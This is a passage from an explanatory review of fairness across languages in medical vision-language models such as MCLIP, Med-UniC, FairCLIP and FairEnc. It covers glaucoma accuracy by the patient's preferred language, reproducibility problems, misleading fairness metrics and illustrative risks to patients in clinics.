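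Removing race didn't make the models fairer, either. The AUC gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups barely changed, from 7.1 to 7.0 points. As with LEACE, the removal was only linear, and a neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered embeddings. The results therefore apply to simple classifiers but may not hold for other models that use the embeddings.

Other studies report a closer connection between encoded attributes and unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found information about race, sex and age in models for X-rays, skin and eye images, and concluded that encoding such attributes leads to unfairness. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero's features predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 92%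 and that the model more often wrongly labels women, younger adults and Black patients as healthy. They suggest that the first finding could explain the second.

Finding both language clustering and unfairness in one model doesn't establish that the clustering causes the unfairness. Kim and colleagues found a 5.9-point difference in AUC between racial groups in CheXzero, but removing race lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.13 points. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this more directly by measuring whether fairness changes with how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as race.

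Language could behave like sex in one dataset and like heart failure in another, depending on whether a disease is more common in one language's reports. If it is, removing the language component could lower accuracy on that dataset, even if it made the model more reliable on others.

### Why steering can help when erasing doesn't

Han and colleagues erased language information from final embeddings, while Wang and colleagues shifted activations that the model then processed further. That processing often includes non-linear steps, and a shift made before such a step can have effects that no later correction can undo.

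Suppose a step in the model adds a number for the finding to a number for the language and replaces any negative sum with zero. The finding is +1 for an effusion and −1 for no effusion, and the language is 0 for English and −2 for Bulgarian. In English, the results are 1 and 0, so they still differ. In Bulgarian, the sums are −1 and −3, and both become 0. Erasing the language after this step can't restore the difference, but adding 2 to the Bulgarian sums before the negatives become zero would preserve it.

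This may explain why the two studies got different results, but neither tested it. The studies used different kinds of models, and Han and colleagues worked with everyday photographs. To test this explanation, researchers could apply both interventions to the text encoder of one dual encoder and score the same prompts each time.

Med-UniC would be a good candidate because researchers could run the first part without retraining the model. With only two languages, LEACE would remove only one direction from the text embeddings. Researchers could then repeat the English and Spanish tests on the Stanford X-rays and compare the results with those obtained after removing random directions. If the scores stayed the same, the linear part of the text clustering would not be affecting those diagnoses.

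The image embeddings would need a separate test. Researchers could fit LEACE to X-rays that show the same findings but come from the two different hospitals, to avoid erasing differences in disease.

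## Accuracy by the patient's own language, and the risk in clinics

Whether a model is fair to speakers of different languages depends partly on the definition of fairness. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) proposed several definitions and tested them on an early version of MCLIP, the multilingual model that copies CLIP's English text encoder. The model did well by one definition and failed by another.

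### Defining fairness across languages

Individual fairness means that a model treats similar sentences similarly. Let $S(v,t)$ be the cosine similarity between an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$, and let $t_L$ and $t_{L'}$ be the embeddings of the same caption in two languages. A model is individually fair at level $\alpha$ if, for every image and caption,

$$|S(v,t_L)-S(v,t_{L'})|\le\alpha\,\lVert t_L-t_{L'}\rVert.$$

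A smaller $\alpha$ makes the condition stricter. Wang, Liu and Wang proved that $\alpha$ is at most about $1/\lVert t_L\rVert$ when the two embeddings are close. The actual value was much smaller than this bound on 1,000 everyday photographs with English and German captions.

This is a weak guarantee, because the right-hand side grows with the distance between the embeddings. An encoder that places two languages far apart may give them very different similarities to the same image and still pass. In the earlier toy example, English "effusion" at (2, 1) and its Spanish translation at (−2, 1) are 4 apart. An image at (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 to the English word and −0.32 to the Spanish one. Dividing the difference by 4 gives 0.32, which is below $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, so an encoder with severe language clustering would pass.

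Group fairness requires a model to be equally accurate in every language. Wang, Liu and Wang measure departures from it as

$$\text{Gap}(L,L')=|\text{Acc}_L-\text{Acc}_{L'}|,$$

where $\text{Acc}_L$ is the accuracy in language $L$. This is the size of the language gap, and the model failed this test. When it had to match photographs to captions, it was right 50.4% of the time in English and 45.6% in German.

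Those German captions were translations. When German speakers wrote their own captions while looking at the photographs, accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 59.2% for a corresponding set of English captions. The gap grew from 4.8 to 22.9 points, perhaps because the model had learned other languages by aligning them with English. German and English writers may also have described different details. A test that uses only translated prompts could therefore underestimate the gap for doctors who write in their own words.

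Changing the language can also change how a model treats different groups of people. Wang, Liu and Wang used 10,940 photographs of faces and had the model choose between "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a woman" in eight languages. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for two of those languages.

| Faces | English prompts: women / men | Russian prompts: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.9 / 83.5 | 88.4 / 87.6 |
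| White | 95.1 / 95.2 | 93.0 / 96.4 |
| Average of seven racial groups | 94.6 / 91.5 | 93.0 / 93.7 |

In all seven groups, switching to Russian lowered accuracy for women and raised it for men. With Russian prompts, the model evidently classified some borderline faces as "man" instead of "woman". This nearly closed the accuracy gap between Black women and Black men but opened one between white women and white men. Translating a pair of medical prompts could likewise replace some missed cases with false alarms, and this could affect some patients more than others.

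Wang, Liu and Wang would call a model fair in this respect if the gap between two groups of people were the same in every language. A model that was 7 points less accurate for Black men than for Black women in all eight languages would meet this definition.

Accuracy varied much more with the prompt language when the model classified age. The model recognised 5.8% of infants with English prompts and 89.4% with German ones, although the ages appeared as the same numerals in both. But with one of the two image encoders, the model identified the right age group for only 25.8% of all faces when prompted in German. It had probably labelled many older people as infants.

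### Do more languages mean more stereotypes?

*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) examines three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. It compares how closely the models match photographs of different groups to prompts about crime, trustworthiness and power. The paper concludes that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart, and that languages with grammatical gender worsen the biases.

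Their results support this for some models. With English prompts, the score for linking gender with crime was 0.23 for one English-only CLIP model and 0.87 for MCLIP. Their text gives 2.58 for a third model, NLLB-CLIP, but their detailed results list that figure under race. The gender score listed there is 0.07, compared with 1.19 for an English CLIP model with the same type of image encoder.

The score is also hard to compare across languages. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are two groups' average similarities to a prompt, the score is the difference between them divided by whichever is smaller in absolute value. Suppose the averages are 0.25 and 0.24 in English, which gives a score of 0.04. If a language offset lowered both by 0.23, they would be 0.02 and 0.01, and the score would rise to 1 even though the difference would still be 0.01. Some of the high scores in other languages could therefore come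 from such an offset rather than from stronger stereotypes. Mistranslation is another possible cause, since a language model translated the prompts and the researchers checked only a few.

### Patients who prefer Spanish

Both of those studies changed the language of the prompt, whereas the Harvard-FairVLMed dataset records the patient's own language. For *FairCLIP*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected the dataset's eye images and doctors' notes from 10,000 people who received care at Massachusetts Eye and Ear in Boston for glaucoma, a disease that can cause irreversible blindness. A separate test of the patient's field of vision determines whether a record is labeled as glaucoma, so the label doesn't depend on how the doctor worded the note.

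Of these patients, 92.5% prefer English, 1.7% prefer Spanish and 0.8% prefer another language. The preference of the remaining 5.0% is unknown. About 170 patients therefore prefer Spanish, and most of them are in the training data. If the 2,000 test patients have the same mix, only about 34 of them prefer Spanish.

There are too few Spanish speakers for a precise comparison. According to *Deep Learning-Based Glaucoma Detection Using Clinical Notes*, 50.48% of all the patients have glaucoma. If the proportion is the same among the Spanish speakers, an AUC of 75% for them has a standard error of about 8.5 points, compared with 1.1 for English speakers. Moving one Spanish-speaking patient with glaucoma from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the group's AUC by almost 6 points.

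Researchers would need about 590 Spanish speakers to reduce the standard error to 2 points. Spanish speakers make up 1.7% of patients, so a test set would need about 35,000 people to include that many. It would be much easier to recruit Spanish speakers deliberately.

The notes that Luo, Shi and colleagues print are in English, as expected from a Boston hospital. If the rest are too, the text encoder never receives a Spanish note, so language clustering can't cause a difference in accuracy between English and Spanish speakers. Such a difference could instead come from age, other eye diseases or how advanced the glaucoma is. The notes can also mention a patient's background, so the model could learn to associate that background with the image.

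### Making the groups' similarities match

Luo, Shi and colleagues tried to reduce differences between groups by adding a penalty to CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda\sum_a d(D,D_a).$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of similarities between each image in a batch and its own note, and $D_a$ is the same distribution for group $a$, such as Spanish speakers. The Sinkhorn distance $d$ measures roughly how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other, with an extra term that makes the calculation easier. If the similarities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the whole batch but 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for Spanish speakers, each value would have to move by 0.1.

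The penalty does not take the diagnosis into account, so reducing it to zero would not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose two patients with glaucoma, one who prefers English and one who prefers Spanish, both have images with a similarity of 0.6 to their notes. The penalty treats them as equal. But the first image could have similarities of 0.30 to "A photo of glaucoma" and 0.25 to "A photo of non-glaucoma", and the second could have the reverse, 0.25 and 0.30. The model would miss the second patient's glaucoma.

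Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the FairCLIP experiments and found that the published code did not match the paper. For each image, the code added up the image's squared similarities to every note in the batch, so other patients' notes affected the penalty. The code also used the test data to select the best version of each model, which tends to inflate the final score. Bakker and colleagues selected models on separate data and wrote a version of the code that follows the paper, with new training settings.

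*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) later compared its own method with FairCLIP and several others. The table gives zero-shot AUC, in percent, by the patient's preferred language. Each figure averages three training runs, and all the models had trained on the Harvard images and notes.

| Study and model | English | Spanish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Shi and colleagues: CLIP | 67.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
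| Luo, Shi and colleagues: FairCLIP | 70.2 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| Bakker and colleagues: CLIP | 70.3 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Bakker and colleagues: FairCLIP, published code | 64.4 | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| Bakker and colleagues: FairCLIP, rewritten code | 71.4 | 69.7 | 58.9 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues: CLIP | 68.7 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues: FairCLIP | 64.9 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues: FairEnc | 74.5 | 68.0 | 61.7 |

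With the published code, FairCLIP reduced the distance for Spanish speakers, as its penalty was designed to do, from about 28,900 in CLIP to 264. But their AUC also fell, from 62.8% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. Bakker and colleagues trained another model to even out differences by race and gender but not language. It averaged 73.7% for Spanish speakers but varied by about 12 points between runs, so this is not evidence that the method works. With the rewritten code, FairCLIP did better than CLIP for Spanish speakers but worse for speakers of other languages. Across all the patient characteristics they tested, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy or fairness.

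### Which group does the model favour?

Luo, Shi and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested favour Spanish speakers, although English speakers have the higher score in every row of the table. Their conclusion comes from a different test, in which they trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings using patients with known diagnoses. The table compares CLIP before and after training on the Harvard images and notes.

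| Study and model | English | Spanish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Shi and colleagues: before | 77.3 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Luo, Shi and colleagues: after | 80.8 | 74.4 | 66.9 |
| Bakker and colleagues: before | 76.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Bakker and colleagues: after | 79.5 | 79.4 | 67.2 |

Spanish speakers had the highest score before this training, but in the original study they fell behind English speakers afterwards. With so few patients, a handful of changed rankings can reverse the order. Luo, Shi and colleagues report the 84.0% with a variation of only 0.16 points, but that is the variation between repeated training runs on the same patients. The uncertainty from having about 34 patients is around 7 points.

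Both studies found a drop of about 8 points for speakers of other languages, and a similar drop of 7 to 8 points with BLIP-2, another vision-language model. Training on notes that mostly concern English speakers may have made the image embeddings less useful for everyone else. However, all four comparisons use the same small group of test patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate groups would be.

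The gap between English and Spanish speakers was small when Luo, Shi and colleagues trained the whole model on known diagnoses. In the *FairCLIP* supplement, Spanish speakers scored between 78.1% and 80.6% across four models, 1 to 3 points below English speakers. Over all the methods in these three studies, the AUC for Spanish speakers ranges from 49.2% to 84.0%, which is too wide to give a dependable estimate of how accurate a model is for them.

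### Fairness scores that can mislead

The fairness measures in these studies can also improve while a model gets worse for the people it is supposed to help. One is the demographic parity difference, the gap between the highest and lowest group shares of patients the model calls positive. Another is the difference in equalized odds, the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of diseased patients the model finds and the other in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

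The published FairCLIP code made Bakker and colleagues' model fairer across languages by both measures. The demographic parity difference fell from 7.4 to 5.3 points and the difference in equalized odds from 17.4 to 9.3, but the AUC for Spanish speakers dropped to the level of guessing. Neither measure requires accurate predictions, so a model that labeled every patient positive would score a perfect zero on both.

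Luo, Shi and colleagues rely mainly on the equity-scaled AUC, for which Mehda and colleagues describe Harvard-FairVLMed as the standard testbed:

$$\text{ES-AUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_a|\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_a|}.$$

$\text{AUC}_a$ is the AUC for group $a$, and all values in the formula are fractions between 0 and 1. A group scoring above the overall AUC lowers the equity-scaled AUC as much as a group scoring the same amount below it. In the original study, CLIP had an overall AUC of 77.3% before training on the notes and an equity-scaled AUC of 70.9%. If its score for Spanish speakers had been 77.3% instead of 84.0%, the equity-scaled AUC would have risen to 75.6%. A developer could therefore appear to improve fairness by making the model less accurate for Spanish speakers. Reporting the score of the worst group, as Elhabebe and colleagues also do, avoids this problem.

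### Changing the patient's details in the notes

FairEnc is designed to stop the text encoder from using a patient's background. For each note, Elhabebe and colleagues had the language model Qwen write one version without personal details and five with random ones. If a note describes healthy eyes, for example, one version might add that the patient is 58 and prefers Spanish. A contrastive loss pulls versions of the same note together and pushes other patients' notes away. Because the added details are random, the encoder can't use them to identify the right match.

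The printed versions contain different details about the patient's language, but all are in English. If Qwen had also translated some of them into Spanish, the same loss would have pulled translations closer together. Med-UniC's text losses do not do this.

For images, small networks learn to predict the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language from the embedding, while the image encoder learns to produce embeddings that prevent these predictions. A further loss reduces the statistical connection between the embeddings and these characteristics. Elhabebe and colleagues found that glaucoma rates differed considerably between language groups and between racial groups, so removing information about language and race can also remove medical information. The overall AUC averaged 61.9% when they tried to remove only race and language, compared with 74.0% for all four characteristics.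 The 61.9% figure varied by about 10 points between runs, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

FairEnc had the best zero-shot scores for all three language groups in Elhabebe and colleagues' comparison, but its score for speakers of other languages was almost 13 points below its score for English speakers. With a trained classifier, FairEnc scored 61.1% for speakers of other languages, lower than FairCLIP's 67.4%.

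### How a language gap could reach a clinic

Wan and colleagues and the three glaucoma studies tested models on stored images and did not follow patients whose doctors used the models, so their results show differences in accuracy, not injuries. The terms in Harvard Ophthalmology AI Lab's *Harvard FairVLMed with 10,000 Samples* also forbid using that dataset for clinical decisions or patient care. The made-up examples below show ways language could cause harm.

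The most direct risk arises when a doctor types prompts in a language the model handles less well. This puts the doctor's patients at risk, whatever language they speak. An English-speaking tourist in Alicante could get the less accurate result because the doctor types in Spanish, while a Spanish speaker in Boston gets the result of an English prompt.

Med-UniC's AUCs of 75.4% with English prompts and 71.3% with Spanish ones, on the Stanford X-rays, can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If the clinic sets its cut-off so that 90% of healthy patients fall below it, then

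$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad\text{share of diseased patients found}=\Phi(d-1.28),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For English prompts, $d$ is 0.97 and the model finds about 378 of every 1,000 diseased patients. For Spanish prompts, $d$ is 0.80 and it finds about 313, or 65 fewer.

These rates are an illustration. Wan and colleagues did not report them, their AUCs are averages over several diseases, and real scores may not follow normal distributions. A doctor who also examines the X-ray might find many of the cases the model misses.

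The calculation assumes the clinic sets a separate cut-off for each language. Using the English cut-off for Spanish prompts could do more harm, because translation may raise or lower all the scores. The last two rows of the table assume a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Prompts and cut-off | Found per 1,000 diseased patients | False alarms per 1,000 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts, English cut-off | 378 | 100 |
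| Spanish prompts, Spanish cut-off | 313 | 100 |
| Spanish prompts, English cut-off, scores higher | 426 | 163 |
| Spanish prompts, English cut-off, scores lower | 216 | 57 |

The AUC is 71.3% in each of the last three rows. If the scores fell, the clinic would miss 162 more patients per 1,000 than with English prompts. The cut-off would cause most of these additional misses, and the clinic could prevent those by running the same X-rays through the model in both languages and using the results to set a cut-off for each language.

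Language clustering itself is most likely to cause trouble in searches for similar cases, because the offset doesn't cancel there. For example, a hospital network might have 12 English reports and two Spanish reports of a rare lung disease. If a doctor searches in Spanish and the system ranks Spanish reports of other diseases above all the English ones, the doctor finds two relevant cases instead of 14 and might miss a successful treatment described only in the English reports. Searching the English and Spanish reports separately and showing the best results from each would solve much of the problem.

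A hospital abroad may also get worse results for reasons unrelated to language. Elhabebe and colleagues tested their models on 1,158 eye photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different type of camera from the one in Boston. They considered the images too different for zero-shot diagnosis, so they trained a classifier on the Egyptian photographs. FairEnc had the smallest demographic parity difference between men and women, but its AUC was 71.7%, compared with 75.1% for CLIP. Almost all the patients spoke Egyptian Arabic natively, so the test could not compare language groups. If the camera causes the errors, translating the prompts into Arabic will not correct them.
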